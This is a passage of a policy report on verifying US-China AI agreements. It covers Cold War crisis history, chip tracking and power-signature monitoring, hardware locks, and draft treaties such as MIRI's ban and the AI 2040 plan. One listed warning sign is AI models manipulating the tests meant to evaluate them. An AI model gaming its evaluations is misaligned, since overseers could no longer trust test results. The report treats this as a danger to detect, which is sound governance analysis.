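Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which commanders practised the steps leading to nuclear war. Relations were already very bad. Ten weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. During the exercise, Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American intelligence general in Germany noticed unusual activity but advised against raising NATO's alert.

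A secret review for the US president in 1990 concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He finds no good evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack, and argues that Soviet intelligence knew it was watching an exercise. Unlike the alerts, the leaders' beliefs are not well documented.

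Neither the airliner's destruction nor Able Archer stopped arms control. The United States kept negotiating with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles after the airliner was destroyed. Soviet negotiators walked out on November 23, 1983, less than two weeks after Able Archer ended, but they left because new American missiles were arriving in Western Europe. They had long threatened to walk out if that happened.

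The United States and the Soviet Union developed ways to explain some incidents to each other before they escalated. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach John Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, a direct link for written messages. On June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to help it, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

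The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with naval harassment. American and Soviet ships had collided twice in two days in 1967 while manoeuvring close together in the Sea of Japan. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set common signals and required advance notice of dangerous exercises. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents. These meetings continued through the worst years of US-Soviet relations in the 1980s, probably because they were quiet, technical and useful to both navies.

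Both are confidence-building measures, which reduce misreading without limiting weapons. They work only when neither side wants a confrontation. In 1988, for example, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea to assert a claim over the waters there. The information also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack, and their report went all the way up to President Yeltsin.

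### The causes that recur

In several of these cases, a later government broke or abandoned an earlier one's commitments. Clinton's administration negotiated the Agreed Framework, and Bush's ended it. Yeltsin signed the Budapest Memorandum, which Putin broke. Bush and Tony Blair made the deal with Libya, and their successors bombed the country. Trump withdrew from Obama's agreement with Iran in his second year in office. Governments are likely to change during any agreement that lasts a decade, so this pattern doesn't prove that new leaders caused the breakdowns. Still, each side has to consider how the other government's domestic opponents would treat the agreement.

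Breaches and disputes did the most damage when powerful people already wanted to leave the agreement. Bolton used North Korea's enrichment programme to end a framework he had long opposed, and American officials who wanted Saddam removed took his obstruction as a sign of guilt. The Soviet Union's violation of the germ weapons ban was far larger than North Korea's early enrichment work, but no government saw an advantage in ending the ban.

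None of these agreements ended because of an accident alone. Incidents mostly sped up failures that had other causes. The U-2 incident comes closest to an exception, but it wrecked a summit rather than an agreement, and the dispute over inspections continued afterwards. Sverdlovsk confirmed American suspicions that later evidence justified. The 2026 memorandum collapsed fastest, after clashes between two governments that had been at war ten weeks before they signed it and had left inspections unsettled.

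This is only partly reassuring for AI. During the Cold War, a government that misread an incident could usually wait for more information, because even a real treaty violation would take years to change the military balance. Meselson needed two visits over 14 months to establish what had happened at Sverdlovsk. If an AI agreement gave governments six months to respond, a government investigating a similar incident would have to act before it knew what had happened.

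## Technical tests: what one state could check about another's AI work

An AI agreement would need evidence sooner than Meselson's team could get it in Sverdlovsk. Frontier training leaves more traces than a germ laboratory because it uses thousands of specialised chips that draw power and exchange data for months.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that a state would have to prove about its large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of advanced AI chips for several months:

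1. It did the work it declared.
2. That work kept to the rules.
3. Its declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no hidden data centres, or scattered groups of chips, large enough for a violation.

A state that wants to cheat needs only one false claim to go undetected, so it will choose the one its rival is worst at checking. Suppose inspectors would catch a false record 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. The state would then hide a data centre and face about a 20% chance of discovery, well below the 32% that deterrence required in Gan's game. Better sensors at declared sites would not raise its chance of being caught.

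### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. In principle, each could cover all four claims, so if one failed, another could still cover them.

- **Security features inside AI chips** could record what each chip does and sign the record.
- **Network taps** could log data passing between chips, to see whether it fits the declared work.
- **Analog sensors** could measure physical signs such as power use, to see whether the chips did more work than the state declared.
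- **Whistleblower programmes** could give employees a protected way to report violations.
- **Interviews** could reveal violations through inconsistent answers.
- **National intelligence agencies** could use spies, intercepted messages and hacking, without the other state's consent.

The three technical layers need years of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until that work is done. Governments could set up the other three much sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

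Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, a model from 2023, lists 287 contributors. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden project, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If only 20 people knew, it would be 18%. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people. A government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and spying at once, so these checks are less independent than they look.

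*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) catalogues dozens of more specific methods and estimates how long each would take to prepare. It assumes strong political support for an agreement and a cheating government willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. The table gives its estimates for the main methods.

| Method | Claim it could support | What it could expose | Time to prepare, estimated in 2024 |
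|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | The declared chips are where the state says they are | The location and size of its computing power | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored exits | Nobody has taken chips away | Deliveries and site routines | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by signal delay | A chip is in roughly the declared place | Its rough location | 2–4 years |
| Satellite images | Nobody is building a large undeclared site | Little that rivals cannot already see | Under 1 year |
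| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups are not sharing a large training run | Little about the model | Under 1 year |
| Power and activity signatures | Chips are still doing approved work | Code, while inspectors record the signature | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples of work | The work happened as declared | Code, data and weights, if security fails | 1–5 years |

Inspectors can often rely less on technology if they have more access. Those who could read all the code in a data centre would not need an elaborate sensor to tell training from inference, but few governments would give a rival's inspectors that access.

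Training spreads one job over thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a few dozen chips can answer customers' questions with little outside communication. Inspectors could therefore hinder training but still allow chips to answer questions by dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. They would check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. The limits might interfere with permitted work on images and video, and would become less useful if developers learned to train with less communication.

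### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips more than buildings, because a state could use chips in several places for one training run. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Each state would declare its existing chips, and inspectors would count them and check the identity of a random sample. Cameras would then monitor for removals, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. The INF Treaty similarly used declarations and guards at missile factory gates.

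A register would give a rival a list of possible targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Response times could also help to prove where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that measures how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signed answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the question, the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, since the signal travelled both ways. An operator can delay an answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. The check fails if somebody copies the chip's secret signing key, because another machine could then answer in its place. The paper suggests that governments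 first use such checks to enforce export controls, which would test them before a treaty depended on them.

None of this accounts for chips that were already missing when the agreement began. Satellites can spot a large site and its power supply being built, but they struggle to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, or sometimes from another industrial building. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could detect sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s or more (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022). That figure comes from one study, and the paper warns that researchers have not looked closely enough at states that actively hide their sites. The fourth claim is therefore probably the weakest, and intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

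### How a chip could prove what it ran

At a declared site, the difficulty is proving what the chips did without handing over the model. An article in Lawfare describes the general solution, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and the other receives only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data.

Two standard tools make this possible. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. With both tools, a chip could prove its work in five steps:

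1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, and the inspecting state receives a matching public key that can check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot lets it run only approved system software.
3. That software hashes the code, the data, and the model's weights before and after each job, and the chip signs the hashes.
4. The inspected state loads its encrypted records into a sealed area of a chip, where only a program that both states have examined can read them.
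5. The program compares the records with the signed hashes, checks them against the rules, and reports only whether they pass.

The inspecting state has to trust that nobody has copied the key, that the software logs every job, and that neither the chip's designer nor its manufacturer has added a hidden flaw. The inspected state has to trust that the sealed area doesn't leak. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of such features. New software can fix some flaws, but others require new chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

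Scale is another obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that Nvidia's version of the sealed area is better suited to jobs on one chip than to verifying a whole frontier training run. This finding relies on an earlier assessment that the feature did not yet work across many chips, and Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would fix this.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

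Because rivals may never agree to trust the same processor, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose leaving the AI chips alone and monitoring the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world:

1. Inspectors confirm that all traffic passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway removes places in the traffic where someone could hide a message, then hashes the contents.
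3. The hashes go to the inspecting state through a glass splitter, which sends an identical copy of the light signal to the inspected state. The inspected state can therefore confirm that only hashes are leaving.
4. The inspected state keeps the original data.
5. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random. The inspected state must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that the declared model gives the recorded answers.

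The inspecting state never sees the data, and the inspected state cannot change a record afterwards without changing its hash. Some steps need random numbers, which the two states generate together so that neither can choose them.

The inspectors can check a random sample instead of every record. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. If 1% are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance.

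Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would catch the results of secret work as they left the building, but not the work itself, so a state could in principle train a forbidden model inside and take it out on the day the state quit the agreement. Cankaya and colleagues plan further taps between the chips to narrow this gap.

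Re-running the work is also harder than it sounds, because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a cheat could try to hide something within that allowance. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on equipment that states could quickly add to existing data centres, proposes re-running the work on several different kinds of trusted machine. In this design, the evidence would identify each pass of data through a model, which chip ran it and when. Inspectors could then check which model a state was using and whether it was training a new one.

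The secure facility would hold some of the inspected state's most valuable secrets. Both states would guard it. The inspected state would control what information could leave, and the other state would make sure nobody had tampered with the machines.

### What experiments have shown

The most detailed test so far uses only the electric current flowing into a chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. For part of that time, the chip processed prompts, generated answers or sat idle, as its operator had declared. At other times it trained a model, either openly or with one of five kinds of disguise.

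Earlier researchers had used labelled examples to teach programs to recognise AI training. The programs in two 2026 studies that Kimpson summarises were 97% and 98% accurate, but detection fell as low as 43% against some disguises they had not seen. Kimpson instead taught a program only what the declared work looked like, so that it would flag anything else. A cheat then has to imitate particular permitted work closely, which is harder than just not looking like training.

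The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, whatever the disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among normal work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Even this low rate could be a problem in a real data centre. If 10,000 chips each had a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 1,100 an hour, though the rate is uncertain because it is based on only one alarm. Inspectors would not need to investigate each alarm, because a large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips together. But a routine software update might do the same.

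The method also depends on the first recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor sounded an alarm during 99.97% of idle time, so inspectors would quickly notice the mistake. Other errors gave no warning. With one badly prepared recording, the monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to work perfectly. Inspectors could detect this failure by running some training themselves and checking for an alarm. But that test doesn't catch every fault, and even a little forbidden work in the recording could make the monitor miss some hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the site while they made the recording.

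Kimpson tested the monitor on one chip running a model with 168 million weights, a far smaller system than a frontier data centre. The test also did not include an operator who had studied the monitor and adapted to it.

Other tests are larger but have produced fewer published results. Amodo, which hosted Kimpson's chip, is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of H200s and re-runs samples of the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which should make the results more useful than a developer's own claims. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that used sealed computing to run safety tests confidentially.

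Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured how much extra information leaked during six narrow verification tasks and found ways to reduce the leakage. Daley cautions that success on these tasks does not show that a whole inspection system could protect secrets from a hostile government.

IFP wants the US government and industry to build shared test sites and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. Beijing would want its own engineers to take the equipment apart rather than rely on an American demonstration.

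Governments also have to decide what happens when monitoring detects unusual computing activity. AMC Insights (2026) proposes an automatic inspection, because states have historically been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful protector. Automatic inspections would avoid the obstacle that the Soviet veto created for the germ weapons ban. They would work only if false alarms were rare enough that inspectors were not constantly visiting innocent sites.

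### Hardware that enforces the limit

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to show whether a state is keeping to a limit and to enforce that limit. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small security processor attached to each AI chip. A tamper-proof case protects both and disables the device if someone tries to open it. The processor could confirm what the chip had done and block it from breaking agreed rules. In one version, the chip stops working unless its licence is regularly renewed.

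Locking chips would reduce what a state gains from racing alone in the trust dilemma. A state that leaves an agreement that relies only on inspection can use all its chips the next day. If the chips were locked, it would have to defeat the locks first or make do with chips it had hidden, so its head start would be smaller.

Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the cheating follower in his main example had only a tenth of its chips, it would do its own research at about a third of the speed. If it kept learning from the leader's earlier discoveries at the same rate, and neither side added chips, it would take about 20 months to catch up instead of 12, giving the betrayed state about eight more months to respond.

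But the betrayed state's chips would have the same locks. If the state needed two months to get permission to remove them, it would lose part of that gain. The agreement would need a release procedure that worked quickly for a victim and could not be triggered by a false accusation.

Each state would fear that the other had built a secret weakness into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the hardware together and justify every design choice. Alternatively, each side could supply its own security processor, and the chip would run only if both processors authorized it. They hope the extra hardware would add little to the price of an AI chip.

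Inspectors would also have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one device in a thousand. If a factory secretly altered 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one 63% of the time. If it altered 100, the chance would be about 10%. Random testing is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than at preventing the theft of a finished model, for which one altered device might be enough.

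Millions of existing AI chips have no such locks. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could develop a case and processor for these chips in one to two years, and that making and fitting them would take about another year. Inspectors could fit them only to chips they can find. A state could keep unlocked chips for a secret project, so flexHEGs would still need a register and people looking for hidden sites.

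A lock that can stop forbidden work might also let a rival stop permitted work. If both governments had to approve each licence, either could shut down the other's hospitals, banks or military systems during a crisis. A state that expected this might break the locks early, even if it would otherwise have kept to the agreement.

Baker and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which each state issues its own licences and the other can see but not block them. This prevents either state from stopping the other's work by withholding licences, but it also removes much of the enforcement. The inspecting state would learn that its rival was running unapproved work, but would still have to decide how to respond.

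### What counting computation would miss

All these methods use computation as a proxy for dangerous capability, but better algorithms weaken the link between the two. If a forbidden model needs 40,000 H100s today and that number falls by two thirds each year, a state could train the model with about 4,400 after two years. A site that size would be well below the 10,000 at which *How to Catch a GPU* suggests detection is possible. Governments could lower the treaty's threshold to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch many more ordinary data centres.

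A state can also make an existing model more capable without a large new training run. Daley notes that a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, can do more if its operator lets it compute for longer. Developers can also improve a finished model with comparatively little further training. A monitor that proved a data centre was doing only inference would miss the longer computation and might miss the further training.

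This gap matters most for automated AI research, the activity that worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Thousands of copies of a permitted model could design better algorithms while the chips ran only inference. To stop that, inspectors would need to know which model was running and what its operator was using it for. That information is much closer to a company's core secrets than a count of its chips.

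*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how states might verify limits on the research itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds or thousands of people with the necessary skills, to confirm that they have not joined a secret project. This could work while such projects need human experts, but it would intrude on many people who had done nothing wrong. A new algorithm is also far easier to hide than a data centre. The paper warns that studies of verification could themselves help states to evade it.

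Small hidden sites remain a problem even if algorithms stop improving, because a copied frontier model could be dangerous on a small number of chips. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of most of their methods because monitoring it would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and perhaps home computers.

Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They expect it to be most useful for watching the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what smaller projects will later build. Governments that needed more time could also limit the manufacture of AI chips and the large experiments that lead to better algorithms, at a much higher cost to the rest of the economy.

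## Draft agreements: what each side would promise and what would back the promise

Verification can show that a state has broken a promise, but an agreement also has to define what each state promises, who judges disputed evidence and what a state loses by breaking a promise. Researchers have proposed several sets of terms for the United States and China, ranging from a ban that could last decades to a pact that would let both keep developing AI until agreed warning signs appeared.

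### A ban that could last decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, thinks a superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Its researchers have drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence, or let anyone else develop it on its territory, until it is safe.

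The limits count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |

These limits are far below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the maximum, and by that year developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the maximum. People could keep using existing models.

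States would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about four years at half their rated speed to perform 10²⁴ operations, so one unmonitored group of that size could not break the ban quickly. But it could pass 10²² operations in about two weeks, so the approval rule would rely partly on honest reporting.

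The draft restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶. The parties would therefore control or ban work on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many sites. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would remain legal. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

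Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets. It would last until governments could control misuse and researchers had for years reliably solved problems of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

The ban would do little to slow a state that openly stopped complying. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in under six hours and reach a hundred times the limit in just over three weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that keeping the chips makes breakout too quick. If states destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use. The draft keeps the chips and relies on verification and willingness to enforce the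 ban.

A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, the other parties could make sure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. A government that was leaving in order to race would have little reason to cooperate, but its refusal would be an obvious breach that nobody would have to infer from satellite images. The clause might also discourage states from joining, because a government that came to see the agreement as unfair could leave lawfully only after giving up the means to compete.

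Scher and colleagues designed the agreement to take effect before anyone trained a model that could do much of AI research by itself. They warn that once such a model exists, an agreement would also have to control inference, which means more intrusive inspection. If the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are right about how close their companies are to building one, negotiators may already need those stricter terms.

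MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign the full text immediately. MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual route:

1. Both governments promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and research at home and share limited information.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, disclose the capabilities of their most important systems and notify each other before major training runs.
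3. They negotiate limits and test verification methods together.
4. They sign the agreement, and other countries join.

A government that planned to race could complete the first two stages without giving up much, so the other side would learn little about its intentions from them. The stages would still be useful practice. For example, each side could compare the other's notices of training runs with its own intelligence and learn how often honest declarations look suspicious.

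### Force as a guarantee

Article XII of MIRI's draft lets parties act against anyone when there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. They could restrict trade, assets and visas, appeal to the UN Security Council and, in extreme cases, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks. A party could use force only in an emergency or after trying everything else. It would have to limit harm to others, explain itself publicly and stop using force once the forbidden work ended. The agreement's Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

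MIRI argues that states attack threats to their security with or without a treaty. On this view, rules could make such attacks rarer and narrower. The rules could also reassure a state that is holding back, because its rival would expect to lose a forbidden project before finishing it.

How much the article reassures a party depends on that party's power. The United States and China would gain some confidence that no third country could build superintelligence while they waited. They would gain less confidence in each other, because each has nuclear weapons and might reasonably doubt that the other would dare to bomb its data centres. The threat of a cyberattack would be more credible, but the target could repair much of the damage and might deny having a forbidden project.

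For a smaller country, the article could be a reason to stay out. Its chips would be at a few declared sites, which would make inspection easier but also show an attacker where to strike. Iraq and Iran both feared that inspectors would supply targets. The evidence might also be wrong. In the earlier example of quarterly reviews, nearly a third of first alarms were false. If the United States or China attacked because of a false alarm, the victim could expect little from the review, because the Council decides unanimously and the attacker would have a vote.

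The exception for emergencies adds to the danger, because a government that thought superintelligence was weeks away could call almost any suspicion an emergency. A narrower clause might allow force only after the accused state had refused to let inspectors visit the site. A compliant state could then prevent an attack by letting them in, although this would be a hard choice if it had other secrets there, as Iraq did.

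### Plan A: a pause, then a shared restart

The scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* aims instead for a slower path to superintelligence. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and companies in several countries then develop AI slowly, reaching superintelligence in 2040. In the post that launched *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say they would have expected it in 2030 without the agreement. The group recommends this scenario but doesn't predict that governments will follow it. Semafor describes the proposed pause as temporary, to give the industry time to prepare for safe development.

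According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. There would be no global regulator. The summary includes an estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. The other 1% could still matter. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 1% would be 200,000, although a cheat would first have to gather them.

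Plan A would make AI research public, including training code and algorithms, but companies would keep their model weights secret. A company that found a better algorithm could not keep it from competitors, so it would have less to gain by racing. Chinese companies could also catch up without stealing anything.

Secret projects could read the same research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, compares three levels of openness.

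| What outsiders could learn | Share of progress that secret projects could use |
|---|---|
| Almost all training code and algorithms | 38% |
| Only safety findings that isolated auditors release | 24% |
| Almost nothing | 7% |

The figures are one person's estimates. They illustrate a drawback of reassuring a rival by publishing research. Each state learns more about what the other's declared projects are doing, but the published research also helps a state that is cheating.

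As a further guarantee, the plan would have each country build its new data centres where it could not defend them against its rival. After the agreement, the United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada, next to the United States. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own chips as it left, so that neither could use the new data centres in an AI race. Both would then fall back on smaller stores of chips that they had agreed in advance.

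This arrangement could make hidden chips more valuable. Suppose each state has 100 units of computing power near its rival and 5 in its agreed store, and one state has hidden 1 more. While the agreement lasts, the hidden unit adds less than 1% to that state's total. If both states destroy the exposed chips, the cheating state has 6 units to its rival's 5, a 20% lead. Larger stores would shrink this advantage but leave more chips for a race.

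*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a teammate's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening in its first ten years. It also gives a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force the parties to act. If those risks were independent, the agreement would have about a 40% chance of avoiding both.

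The post argues against a complete halt because the agreement might collapse. A 50% risk over ten years is about 7% a year, and at that rate an agreement would have only a one in eight chance of lasting 30 years. But a ban that held back chips and algorithms might make a collapse less dangerous, since the race would restart from a lower level. Plan A adds computing power during the slowdown, and in Gan's model a pause with growing computing power stopped being worthwhile before the end of its second year.

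Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can reveal a violation but doesn't give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement. Plan A does offer reasons, such as access to each other's research and the loss of chips if the agreement collapses. Those reasons would weaken if one government thought it could win with its agreed store and whatever it had hidden. Friedman also argues that the plan would have the American government control industry as much as China's does and make China as open as the United States. Both governments would find these changes difficult.

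### Agreeing on when to brake

The terms of Wagman's pact are easier for governments to accept at the start. The two states would not have to agree on a speed limit or on values such as privacy. They would list early signs of dangers that neither wants, and agree which kinds of development to slow or pause if those signs appeared before safeguards were ready. The signs could include:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without supervision;
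- models becoming better at manipulating the tests meant to evaluate them;
- a sharp increase in dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- an unusual rise in the use of computing power;
- development methods that make it much harder for people to see what an AI system is doing.

Because a warning sign is not necessarily a breach, both sides could pause without either accusing the other of cheating, which might make a false alarm less damaging.

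The drawback is that a state has to notice the sign and admit to it. If only the state that reports a sign has to slow down, it falls behind by being honest. If both have to slow down, the leader still has more reason than the follower to hide a sign, because a pause delays its victory. The follower may want to raise the alarm too often. The pact would therefore need inspectors who could see test results for themselves.

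Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes similar early-warning thresholds, but would require developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. Under this rule, a developer must wait when the evidence is unclear, whereas it could continue if the rule required proof of danger instead. Rivals would probably find it harder to agree on the burden of proof than on the list of dangers.

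Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, proposes enforcement modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Wagman, who used to chair FATF's risk group, argues from that work that rules should be based on results, because technical procedures for AI would be out of date within months. Panels of experts from governments and companies should assess both states and companies. Those that comply should gain access to markets and cooperation, and those that don't should face rising costs. Wagman considers an understanding between the US and China essential, but says a wider group such as the G20 would have to add pressure.

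The FATF's record is less encouraging for an agreement between great powers. Its public lists of countries with weak controls work because banks elsewhere become wary of doing business with those countries. Banks seem very unlikely to treat the United States the same way. In 2016 the FATF criticised the United States for failing to find out who really owned American companies. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF did not blacklist the United States. A similar body for AI could probably put pressure on smaller countries, but Washington and Beijing would have to restrain each other.

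### Trade pressure and a fair share

Trade is one way for them to do so. Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, combine a threat to restrict trade with terms that don't keep China in second place. An example with invented payoffs shows how each part makes the other more effective.

Fairer terms need less pressure and can survive when the pressure weakens. Suppose China values racing at 40, a deal between equals at 38 and a deal that keeps it second at 30. The threatened loss of trade has to lower the value of racing by more than 2 to make the equal deal better, and by more than 10 to make the unequal deal better. If China later found other markets and the threatened loss shrank to 5, it would keep the equal deal but leave the unequal one.

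Throttling can be partial and reversible, which makes it suitable as a first response to a suspected breach. But China has to believe the pressure will stop if it complies. Iraq had no such assurance in the 1990s, and Iran lost its sanctions relief while complying with the 2015 nuclear deal. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need.

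An agreement could avoid fixing China in second place by letting both sides reach the same ceiling before a freeze, but this would remove the American lead. In Gan's model, agreements between nearly equal rivals need more monitoring or end sooner. The terms that make China more willing to sign may therefore make the agreement harder to enforce.

The parties could instead compensate the weaker side while leaving some gap in capability. MIRI's draft would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Wagman would offer market access. In Plan A, public research would let dozens of companies reach the frontier. But the plan's emergency stores of chips would reflect the balance of power before the agreement, so China would fall back to a smaller share if the deal collapsed. Chinese negotiators would probably object to that clause.

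The form of compensation matters as well as the amount. If the United States gave China advanced chips, China could use them to train forbidden models after leaving the agreement. If the United States sold only online access to its models, China would depend on a rival that could cut it off at once. One possible compromise comes from Plan A, whose emergency stores could include chips with a particular model's weights built into them. These chips run only that model, so a country could keep using them after the agreement collapsed but could not train a new model on them.

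Regular payments would also give the weaker side a continuing reason to comply, which a single payment at signing would not. This incentive only works if the stronger side keeps paying. Late fuel deliveries were one of the complaints that weakened the Agreed Framework with North Korea.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists doubt that rivals can make reliable promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a system of deterrence that does not depend on promises. They argue that a state will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It might start with a covert cyberattack to spoil a training run, then attack power plants or data centres if that failed. If every state expects this, none gains much by trying to win alone. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

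A government doesn't have to trust its rival under this system, but it has to find the rival's project, recognise that it is dangerous and be able to stop it in time. The rival must also believe that the government will act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

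Faults in AI projects could start a conflict by mistake. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that when trust is low, another state may take a technical failure for a deliberate act. It also expects the speed of AI systems to leave less time to establish the cause. Large training runs are interrupted often. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, or nearly eight a day, during 54 days of training one of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips. Most were caused by hardware. If one in a thousand looked like sabotage, Meta would see a suspicious interruption about every four months at that rate.

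If states relied on sabotage, an operator whose system failed would have good reason to suspect an attack. Its government might retaliate for an ordinary fault, and the accused rival would struggle to prove its innocence. A victim of real sabotage might also mistake it for an ordinary fault and miss the warning that the attack was supposed to send.

States would also have no shared definition of a bid for dominance, so a nervous rival might mistake a company's routine new model for one. A treaty limit gives both sides the same standard, even if they disagree about whether someone has violated it. MIRI's draft and Plan A both keep the threat of destruction but add declared limits and verification, which could settle some suspicions before anyone acts.

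### Unclear evidence and the first suspected breach

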